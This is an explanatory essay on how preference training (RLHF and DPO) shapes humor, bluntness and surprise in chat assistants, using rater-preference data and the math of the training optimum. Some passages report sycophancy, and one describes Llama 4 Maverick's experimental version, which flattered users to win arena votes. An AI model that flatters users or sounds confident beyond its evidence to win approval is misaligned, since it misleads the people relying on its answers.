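# Can preference-trained language models be funny, blunt or surprising on purpose?

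## What would it mean for a trained model to be funny, blunt or surprising on purpose?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models given further training, much of it based on choices between pairs of answers. Users and researchers often describe these assistants as agreeable, repetitive and short on humor. We need to know how the training works, and what humor, bluntness and surprise are, to judge whether the training causes this and whether different training could produce an assistant that jokes, speaks plainly or surprises at the right moments.

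### The training pipeline

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text from a very large body of documents. It continues a prompt and has no particular tendency to answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

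Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers token by token. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe.

Developers then collect paired judgments, in which a rater picks the better of two answers the model gave to the same prompt. Some raters also record how much better it is, but developers commonly keep only which answer won. Lambert points out that the winning answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Likewise, a rater who sees two flat jokes and can't declare a tie still has to pick a winner.

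The judgments serve to train a reward model, a language model adapted to give any answer a single score. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.4 and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is about 60%. A difference of 2 raises it to about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

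With winner-and-loser data, the score reflects how often an answer wins but not how strongly raters prefer it. If 55% of raters love a joke and the other 45% prefer a plain reply, the joke leads by only 0.2 points. A bland answer that 90% of raters find very slightly better than its rival leads by 2.2.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, so pursuing its score without limit tends to produce answers that exploit its errors. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, and the model's training objective becomes:

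maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from which RLHF started. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favors answers that the starting model rarely gave. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, which helps preserve whatever variety the starting model had but also makes it harder to turn a rare kind of joke into a common one.

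Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and trains the model directly on the pairs. This widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, but Lambert notes that both answers can become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. So training on a pair in which the funnier answer wins does not guarantee that the model will produce the funnier answer more often.

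Many current training recipes also include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and some train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Of all the stages, Lambert associates preference training most closely with style, so it is the natural place to look for effects on humor, bluntness and surprise.

### Humor

*Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of computational humor by Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), lists four prominent theories, which trace humor to the release of tension, a feeling of superiority, incongruity, or a norm violation that turns out to be harmless. The incongruity theory, whose core idea is that funny things violate our normal expectations, is dominant in philosophy and psychology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*. Computational work also relies on it, because a language model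 can represent expectations.

*From incoherence to mirth* (Mayerhofer and Schacht, 2015) opens with a joke that shows how incongruity and resolution work. A comedian hopes to die peacefully asleep, like the comedian's grandfather, and "not screaming in terror like his passengers". The set-up leads the listener to picture an old man in bed. The word "passengers" clashes with that picture, and this clash is the incongruity. The resolution comes when the listener realises that the grandfather fell asleep while driving, a second reading in which everything in the set-up is still true.

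A punchline therefore has to be unexpected enough to overturn the listener's mistaken interpretation of the setup, but make enough sense in hindsight to supply a new one. *OpenMic* (2026), which describes a system for generating stand-up comedy, calls this combination "controlled mismatch".

Mayerhofer and Schacht tested the second requirement. They took 48 jokes of this kind and changed only the last word, producing one version with an ordinary ending and another with an ending that made no sense in context. For the grandfather joke, comparable last words would be "passengers" for the original, "brother" for the ordinary version and "curtains" for the senseless one. Sixty-eight people rated the texts on three five-point questions about funniness, so totals could run from 3 to 15. The jokes averaged 8.83, the ordinary endings 5.39 and the senseless endings 5.50. The last two figures do not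 differ significantly, so surprising endings that didn't fit were no funnier than unsurprising ones. All the jokes relied on a sudden reinterpretation, so the result is weaker evidence about absurdist humor or running gags.

The opposite failure is common in language models. Xu and colleagues (2024) found it and named it lazy pun generation, according to Loakman and colleagues. An example is "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time". Both meanings of "dock" appear in the sentence, so everything fits and the reader has nothing left to discover.

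Loakman and colleagues argue that training a language model to maximize the likelihood of text works against incongruity, and Ajayi and Mitra (2026) make the same argument in *HumorGen*. The conflict arises mainly when the model writes, because generation tends to favor the most likely continuation, which is rarely a punchline. The training text includes jokes, so a model that predicts it well must still give a good punchline some probability after a suitable set-up.

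Incongruity alone doesn't make something funny, since a violated expectation can also cause fear or disgust, and some theorists hold that only some humor involves resolution. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem by adding audience preference as a third component, alongside incongruity and resolution. One of its cartoons shows a giant amoeba in an airplane seat. The best caption is a complaint that a single-celled passenger should still have bought two seats. A rival caption about a medical bill costing an arm and a leg is recognizably a joke, but nothing in the scene supports it. Here, humor means an unexpected turn that the audience enjoys and can reconcile with what came before.

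### Bluntness, candor and contrariness

Bluntness is a manner of speaking, in which the model says something plainly and doesn't soften it. Candor concerns the content, and means telling the user what the model's evidence supports, including what is unwelcome. People treat the two as the same in everyday speech, but a model can have either without the other.

Lambert gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one advises practice and sleep and tells the user to "stop overthinking it". The warm one acknowledges the stress first, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. The advice is much the same. The blunt reply is not candid when it opens by assuring the user that all will be well, because the model has no evidence for this.

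Candor and bluntness can occur separately. Suppose a user plans a café that needs 200 customers a day on a street where only 150 people pass. A gentle reply that praises the menu and then explains that too few people pass for the plan to work is candid without being blunt. A curt "Great plan, do it" is blunt but false. It is also sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

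A contrary model disagrees with users whether or not they are wrong. If a test includes only users with bad plans, a contrary model and a candid one look identical because both object every time. When a plan is sound, the candid model agrees, while the contrary model still finds something to criticize. Showing that training has made a model more candid therefore requires cases in which the user is right.

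### Surprise

The technical measure of surprise is surprisal, −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability of a piece of text. In base 2, a continuation with probability one half has 1 bit of surprisal, and one with probability one in a thousand has about 10. Surprisal has some connection to humor. *Dark & Stormy* (2025), a study of sentences from a contest for deliberately bad fiction, cites work by Horvitz and colleagues in which replacing improbable words with predictable ones could remove the humor. But surprisal alone is a poor guide to where the joke is. In the study's own measurements, surprising words were spread fairly evenly through the contest sentences, while in ordinary humor datasets they clustered in the first half, with only a small peak at the end.

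Surprisal is a worse guide to quality, since random characters have very high surprisal. In *Calibrated Surprise*, Zou and Xu (2026) separate surprisal from quality by also asking whether a choice satisfies its constraints, such as character, plot, wording and theme. Their four combinations appear below, with invented examples for a request to mention the moon in one line of a poem about insomnia.

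| | Fits the constraints | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Unexpected** | Excellent: "The moon, my landlord, tries each window twice" | Noise: "The moon, carburetor, eleven of soup" |
| **Expected** | Formulaic: "The moon shines down upon my sleepless bed" | Mediocre: "The moon is very nice to look at" |

Zou and Xu express the idea as mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the uncertainty about the writer's choice before the constraints are known, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. On their account, good writing has a large H(X) and a small H(X|Y). They used a small language model's probabilities to compare 20 literary passages with deliberately degraded versions, and the original scored higher every time. This is a fairly easy test because it does not require the measure to rank two competent passages.

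The formula does not support their further claim that strict enough constraints automatically produce surprise. If nearly every writer would make the same choice anyway, H(X) and H(X|Y) are both close to zero, and the result is correct but dull. Whether an answer is unexpected and whether it is good have to be checked separately. Below, "surprising" describes an answer that is both.

### What "on purpose" means

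People who are funny on purpose intend to be. Nobody can read intentions off a language model's output, so the definition used here concerns behavior only. A model shows a trait on purpose when three conditions hold:

1. The trait appears when it is called for.
2. It stays away when it is not called for.
3. It does not lower the quality of the answer.

Each trait is appropriate under different conditions. A joke can fit when the user asks for one or takes a playful tone. Whether to be blunt depends largely on what the user wants, and an open-ended task such as naming a character leaves room for surprise. But the facts can warrant candor even when the user hasn't asked for it, as with the café owner who needs to hear about the 150 passers-by.

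Each condition is necessary. A model that jokes in every reply, even when someone asks about a bereavement, meets the first but fails the second. A model that never jokes has the opposite problem. The third condition rules out a stale joke told on request and an amusing explanation of a tax rule that gets the threshold wrong.

### Why raising the temperature is not enough

A simple way to make any language model less predictable is to raise its temperature. The model picks each token by sampling from a list of probabilities, and temperature controls how strongly the likely tokens dominate. Each token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the model's raw score for the token and T is the temperature. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at T = 1, the first rises to 99% at T = 0.5. At T = 2, the three become roughly 70%, 22% and 7%.

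The least likely token is now seven times as probable as before, whether it is the perfect punchline or a typing error. Raising the temperature flattens the whole distribution, regardless of why a word is improbable. A fixed setting also adds as much randomness to an answer about a drug dose as to a limerick. A user could raise the temperature only for limericks, but then the user, not the model, would be choosing when to be surprising, and quality would still suffer.

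Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured that damage. They scored originality as the share of short word sequences in an answer that never occur in the model's training data, and had GPT-4o score quality. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either part is low. For example, originality of 0.9 with quality of 0.1 gives only 0.18. They raised the temperature of OLMo-7B, an open base model, from 0.5 to 2.0 on story endings, lines of poetry and problems requiring creative use of tools. Originality kept rising, but novelty rose and then fell as quality dropped, with the turning point differing by task. GPT-4o's scores correlated only moderately with human ones (0.53 to 0.62), though incoherence is among the easier problems to detect.

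An earlier study with human raters, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), found that temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence, with small effects for both. Better sampling rules can reduce this trade-off between novelty and coherence. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) limits the randomness of sampling and outperformed several standard methods at high temperatures. Such a rule helps with the third condition, but it doesn't determine when a surprise is welcome.

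### Surviving training and coming from it

People often confuse two questions about preference training. The first is whether a trait the model already had survives ordinary preference training, in which raters pick the answer they like better. Researchers can test this by comparing the model before and after that training. The second is whether preference training can instill a trait when developers choose the judgments for that purpose. Testing this requires training a model toward the trait and comparing it with an otherwise similar model that did not get that training.

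Ordinary preference training could make a model less funny if raters lean toward familiar text and training amplifies that preference until the model gives only a few stock answers. The same algorithm might still make the model funnier if it were trained on pairs in which the funnier answer always wins. Whether standard training reduces humor is therefore a separate question from whether the algorithm can teach it, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

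Padmakumar and colleagues offer some evidence that originality can survive preference training, contrary to the usual complaint. OLMo-7B-Instruct, which was trained with SFT and DPO, scored higher than its base model on both originality and quality in all three tasks. On poetry, originality measured over five-word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.71, and quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62. The comparison covers only one pair of models and cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of DPO. The originality score also measures how far each answer is from the training data, so a model could score well while giving every user much the same poem.

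Ajayi and Mitra trained a small model on jokes that a model judge had ranked highly, and it beat several much larger systems in comparisons made by the same judge. A second judge produced a similar ranking. Adding DPO on pairs of good and bad jokes brought no further gain, as the model scored 1,128 after SFT alone and 1,124 after SFT and DPO. In this experiment, training instilled something that model judges recognize as humor, but the model learned it by imitating good examples, with no measurable contribution from preference training.

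## Do the people who rate answers prefer bland ones?

Preference training rewards the answers raters choose, so a common explanation for dull assistants is that raters choose dull answers. Several research groups have examined large collections of these choices, and the results depend on what "bland" means. It can mean familiar wording, a formal tone, evasiveness or a lack of jokes, and raters do not treat these properties alike.

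### Familiar wording

Typicality bias is raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text when quality is otherwise equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, expected to find it because of older results in psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The paper expresses the idea as a formula for the score behind raters' choices:

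score = u + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise

Here u is the real usefulness of answer y to prompt x, and log π_ref(y|x) is the log-probability a base model assigns to that answer. If the weight α is positive, raters tend to prefer the more probable of two equally useful answers, while an α of zero means probability has no effect on their preference.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of equally useful answers. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models. The more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

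The effect on any single pair is modest. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher rating, which raises an even chance to about 59%. The paper's headline figure, a gain of 17 to 19 percentage points, is for a change of two standard deviations, from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical.

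Part of this apparent taste for the familiar may be a preference for clarity. When two answers are equally correct but one is muddled, the muddled one will usually be less probable. The analysis also has no term for length. Later words in a long answer are often easier to predict because they have more context, so long answers can look more typical, and raters in several datasets favor long answers.

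In four other preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one under the base model. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, depending on the dataset and the base model, where 50% would mean no relationship. The comparison did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets. The preference for typical text is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

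A later experiment did hold length fixed, but its judges were models, not people. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) had two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, choose the better of two very short stories. On an average pair, the OLMo-2 base model favored the more predictable story by about 2 percentage points. The Zephyr judges leaned slightly the other way, but the effect was not distinguishable from zero. Post-training barely changed how predictability affected either family's choices, but it made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first.

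Typical text can still be funny. A pun that thousands of websites repeat is a very typical answer to a request for a joke. Typicality bias leads raters to prefer that pun to a fresh one, but gives them no reason to prefer an answer without a joke.

### Personality

*Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), measures more broadly which styles of answer raters prefer. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and picks the one that shows more of a given trait, or marks the trait as irrelevant. The toolkit then compares those labels with the raters' choices. The team applied it to about 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers; 10,000 from MultiPref, which has both expert and non-expert raters; and about 8,000 from PRISM, which concentrates on controversial and value-laden subjects.

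They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − 0.5) / 0.5, where p is the share of relevant pairs in which the rater chose the answer with more of the trait. The table converts κ back into p. A value above 50% means raters tended to choose the answer with more of the trait. The last column gives the share of pairs, across the three datasets, in which the judge found a difference.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM | Pairs that differ |
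|---|---|---|---|---|
| More humor | 69% | 73% | 42% | 1–5% |
| More creative and original | 65% | 77% | 69% | 10–22% |
| More enthusiastic | 59% | 73% | 56% | 16–19% |
| More confident | 62% | 65% | 61% | 22–44% |
| More casual language | 60% | 60% | 35% | 7–17% |
| More polite | 51% | 71% | 63% | 34–58% |
| More avoidant | 17% | 49% | 41% | 8–30% |
| Longer | 58% | 68% | 64% | 94–96% |

These figures suggest that raters don't generally prefer bland answers. Raters in all three datasets tended to choose the more creative answer, and Arena voters strongly disliked avoidant ones. Raters also favored humor in two of the three datasets. The exception, PRISM, had only roughly 80 pairs for this comparison, too few to show on their own that raters dislike jokes.

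The humor and creativity labels deserve some caution because neither trait was among the ten for which one author checked the model judge against human labels. Creativity is hard for a model to judge. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their small judges which text was more creative, one chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. Gemini is a far more capable judge, but it might still rate a longer or more polished answer as more creative. The comparison is also a correlation, so raters may have chosen the funnier answer for some other reason.

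*What's In My Human Feedback?* also finds a split over humor, using a different method. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognizable features, and estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. Reddit users favored jokes and informality, while raters in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, disliked both. On Reddit, a witty one-liner in place of advice raised a reply's win rate by 3 points, and slang or colloquial language raised it by 7.

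The setting probably explains much of this. A joke is less welcome in a conversation about abortion than in a casual thread, and raters who mark it down there are applying the second condition for a deliberate trait, that the model leaves it out when nobody wants it. Findeis and colleagues found that taste also varied by task within Chatbot Arena, where voters leaned toward concise, less formal answers for professional emails and longer, more formal ones for résumés and cover letters.

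The last column of the table points to another problem, because raters can reward a joke only if one of the two answers contains it. In MultiPref, the two answers differed in humor in about 2% of pairs and in length in 96%. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary between answers a dataset's measurable preferences. A reward model trained on such pairs learns a lot about length but very little about jokes, even when the raters who see a joke like it.

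### The Llama 4 Maverick case

An episode from 2025 shows how much voters can reward a lively manner. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5. Around the same time, an experimental version reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released model did much worse once LMArena added it, ranking 32nd according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

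LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the released model and compared the two sets of answers. Their strength score multiplies κ by the share of pairs in which the trait is relevant, so a score of 1 means one model showed more of the trait in every pair. The experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for complimenting the user and 0.83 for casual language. It was also less formal and followed requested formats somewhat less strictly.

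That manner was not bland, and voters evidently did not punish it. We can't tell from the ranking gap which trait they liked, because length, formatting, flattery and enthusiasm all changed together, and the two versions may also have differed in ability. The episode is also poor evidence for personality on purpose, because the experimental model was lively almost uniformly. A strength of 0.95 means that it was the more enthusiastic model in roughly 95% or more of pairs, whatever the user had asked.

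### Confident wording

Raters' preference for assertive answers has been studied for longer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to be either cautious or authoritative when writing news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of raters scored overall quality, a second marked errors and a third scored assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers also checked a sample of answers themselves and found that raters missed more factual errors when the wording was assertive.

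That correlation could arise because assertive wording makes an answer seem better or because good answers sound more assured. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters disliked refusals more than any other fault. The comparison of how many errors raters caught therefore excludes refusals.

Later work on much larger datasets found mostly similar results. Confident answers won 61% to 65% of the relevant pairs in all three datasets that Findeis and colleagues examined. Movva and colleagues found that definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit, and that answers expressing uncertainty or deflecting lost 14 points in HH-RLHF. In PRISM, however, answers that asserted a definite opinion lost 8 points compared with neutral ones. Answers that refused to give any personal opinion on a controversial subject lost 14 points. PRISM's raters seem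 to have wanted a model that engages with contested questions without taking a side.

So, at least on practical questions, raters reward the plain, unhedged wording that is part of what makes an answer blunt. This does little to encourage candor, because if raters overlook errors in assertive text, a model can earn the reward by sounding sure whether or not its evidence justifies it. Raters who like confident answers may still dislike unwelcome news, since raters also tend to favor answers that agree with them. In Community Alignment, another dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points.

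### Lambert's argument about voice

In the Interconnects essay *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert argues that current training removes the distinct voice that good writing needs, for several reasons. Developers balance style against many other goals, most of which are easier to measure. They also design for an average user, which suppresses quirks. Good prose takes longer to read, but the people who create training data are often paid a fixed sum per item, which gives them a reason to move on. Training picks up easier signals instead, such as length and flattery. Finally, developers train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, while Lambert thinks the best writing expresses a clear opinion.

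The PRISM and Reddit results are mixed on whether raters prefer neutral answers. Raters penalize opinions on contested subjects but reward definite answers elsewhere, so a model trained on their ratings would have less voice in an opinion column than in writing about cooking.

Lambert's point about hurried readers fits one comparison in MultiPref. Findeis and colleagues found that experts and non-experts had similar preferences, but that non-experts favored long answers more strongly (0.37 against about 0.31 on the strength scale). GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same pairs, favored them at 0.38 and also favored formal language the most. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and model judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, replacing raters with a model judge would worsen the problem Lambert describes. By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred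 answers in HH-RLHF averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on the choice.

Lambert also holds that the familiar chatbot style comes from post-training, not the base model. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that after SFT, OLMo-2's stories were 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's were 25% less, as measured by an unrelated base model. DPO brought no further drop. Predictability is only a rough stand-in for voice, but in these two families the drop came before preference training began, so raters can't be responsible for all of the blandness in a finished assistant.

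Part of the argument is economic, so data about raters cannot test it. Lambert believes no developer will give up performance in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, because the market for prose is small.

### How pooling penalizes divisive answers

A training process can suppress quirks even when many raters love them. Suppose people score two jokes on a ten-point scale. Joke A gets 5 from everyone. Joke B gets 9 from 30% of people and 4 from the other 70%. B has the higher mean:

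0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5

In a paired vote, however, the 70% choose A and the 30% choose B, so A wins 70 to 30. The vote doesn't record the margins, which are one point for the majority and four for the minority. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes would score A about 0.85 higher than B, since ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

With more than two answers, the ranking depends on which answers are being compared. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how many rivals it beats, added up over all the voters. If we add four jokes that everyone rates 4.5, B still has the highest mean of the six, but it loses 70 to 30 to every rival and finishes last. If everyone rates the four new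 jokes 6 instead, A loses to all of them, while 30% of raters still prefer B to each one, so B finishes ahead of A. Pooling therefore hurts a divisive joke most when its rivals are mediocre jokes that nobody minds.

Developers could avoid some of this loss by recording how much better the winner was. They could also give different answers to different people. Giving joke B to the people who love it and joke A to the rest would produce an average score of 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2, higher than either joke achieves alone. Movva and colleagues took a step in this direction by using a few examples from each rater to learn individual weights for subjective features, which improved their predictions of that rater's later choices. They also warn that mixing datasets may combine contradictory signals. A mixture of Reddit votes and HH-RLHF judgments would both reward and penalize jokes.

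### Which kinds of blandness win

Raters can lean toward both typical text and creative answers because the two measurements capture different things. Typicality is an average over every token, and most tokens in any readable answer are ordinary. A story about a bear who works as a tax accountant has an unusual premise, but a writer can tell it in predictable sentences. Raters may like fresh ideas in easy-to-read prose. Testing this would require pairs of answers that vary the idea and the wording separately.

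On present evidence, raters reward bland wording and neutrality on contested subjects. They sometimes reward conventional content too. In Community Alignment, answers lost 7 points for recommending places off the beaten path. Raters generally do not reward evasion, needless hedging or a flat tone, and outside sensitive conversations they tend to choose the funnier answer when they are offered one. But a joke that most people find acceptable still has an advantage over one that a minority loves, because of how developers count the votes.

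## How does preference training turn a mild taste into uniform answers?

Many of the rater preferences that researchers have measured are slight. If 55% of raters prefer a safe reply to an odd joke, an assistant that matched that split would still tell the joke 45% of the time. But RLHF and DPO share an objective that favors a much more lopsided split instead of reproducing the raters' own.

### The optimum of the training objective

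RLHF maximizes E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Both terms are averages over the trained model's answers, so they combine into one:

E[ r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

Taking out a factor of −β gives:

−β · E[ log π(y|x) − log( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between the trained model and the product π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The product isn't yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by Z(x), its total over all possible answers, fixes this and changes the objective only by a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the trained model equals:

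π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, π_ref is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The result, π*, is the distribution that perfect training would reach. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, calls it the "reward-tilted reference", because it multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. When we compare two answers, Z(x) cancels:

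π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) · exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β)

Suppose a user wants a line for a colleague's leaving card. The starting model gives a safe reply 60% of the time and an odd joke 40% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer the safe reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the safe reply against the joke by exp(0.20/0.1) ≈ 7.4, from 1.5 to about 11. The trained model therefore gives the safe reply about 92% of the time. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the model gives the safe reply about 99% of the time.

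The same thing happens when raters lean toward the joke. The table compares the first case with two in which 55% of raters prefer the joke.

| β | Safe reply, from 60% | Joke, from 40% | Joke, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 83% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 97% | 36% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

So the objective has no built-in bias toward blandness. It amplifies whichever answer wins, even if that answer is an odd joke, but the joke is no longer odd once it appears in 97% of leaving cards.

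These values of β are realistic. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1, and Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, a public training codebase. But doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so settings from projects that scale their rewards differently are not directly comparable.

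### A taste for typical text

Typicality bias enters through the reward. Putting the score from Zhang and colleagues, usefulness u plus α · log π_ref(y|x), into the optimum gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally useful answers, the last factor cancels, which leaves the starting distribution raised to a power greater than 1. This favors the answers that were already likely. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and a 60–40 split between two equally useful answers becomes 92–8. Lowering the temperature to one sixth would have the same effect if it acted on whole answers instead of single tokens.

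The formula assumes that RLHF starts from the same base model that defines what is typical. It also uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, so their estimate of about 0.6 can't be used directly in the exponent. Their odds ratio of 1.42 to 1.47, for an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival, is easier to convert. If a reward model learned exactly that ratio, the optimum at β = 0.1 would raise it to the tenth power, multiplying the more typical answer's odds against its rival by 33 to 47 compared with before training.

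Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the effect. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, a reward model that estimates raters' preferences perfectly also reproduces their bias toward conventional answers.

### From a majority to near-certainty

Slocum and colleagues express the optimum in terms of votes. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative, then:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

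In the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r) for each of the two answers is proportional to its share of the vote. Training raises these shares to the tenth power at β = 0.1 and to the hundredth at β = 0.01. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer the first, a fully optimized model gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1. It would reproduce the 80–20 split only at β = 1.

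The result applies to small choices of wording as well as to opinions. Even when raters barely care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, the optimal model uses the same one nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO, and when they asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it frequently named the doctor Amelia.

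The proposition assumes that there are only two answers, that the reward model fits the votes exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Slocum and colleagues extend it to more answers by replacing p with the share of people who like an answer best. This extension works only if a single set of scores can describe everyone's choices, which is impossible when preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

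Some of this sharpening is useful. Raters disagree on about 37% of pairs in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement is probably random error. On factual questions, a model that nearly always follows the majority is better than one that repeats raters' mistakes as often as they make them.

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective makes answers uniform. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the uniformity to the expected reward and treats the penalty as counteracting it. The second account better describes which way each term pushes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, with two possible answers and no penalty, the best policy is to give only the one the majority prefers. The complaint about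 the penalty is really that the same coefficient controls both the reward for variety and how closely the model is held to its starting point.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. This is correct but makes little practical difference, since the losing answer in the 80–20 example keeps a probability of one in a million.

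### Is collapse built into the objective?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that even flawless training would often lose variety, because the model that best meets the training objective gives mostly one kind of answer. They identify two common situations where this happens.

One cause of uniform answers is a weak penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty's strength, β, is 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that started out equally likely makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

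Uniform answers can also arise because training doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward. With no reward gap, β drops out of the ratio of their probabilities. If the starting model tells a stock pun 90 times as often as a fresher pun with the same score, the optimum keeps that ratio at 90 to 1 for every value of β.

A rare answer needs a higher reward to coexist with a common one, and even then the two coexist only within a narrow range of β. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers end up equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the difference between their starting log-probabilities. For the joke that starts at 1% against a safe reply at 99%, this happens at β ≈ 0.044. At β = 0.06 the joke's share is about 22%, and at β = 0.03 it is about 89%. Each pair of answers balances at its own value of β, so no single β can balance them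 all.

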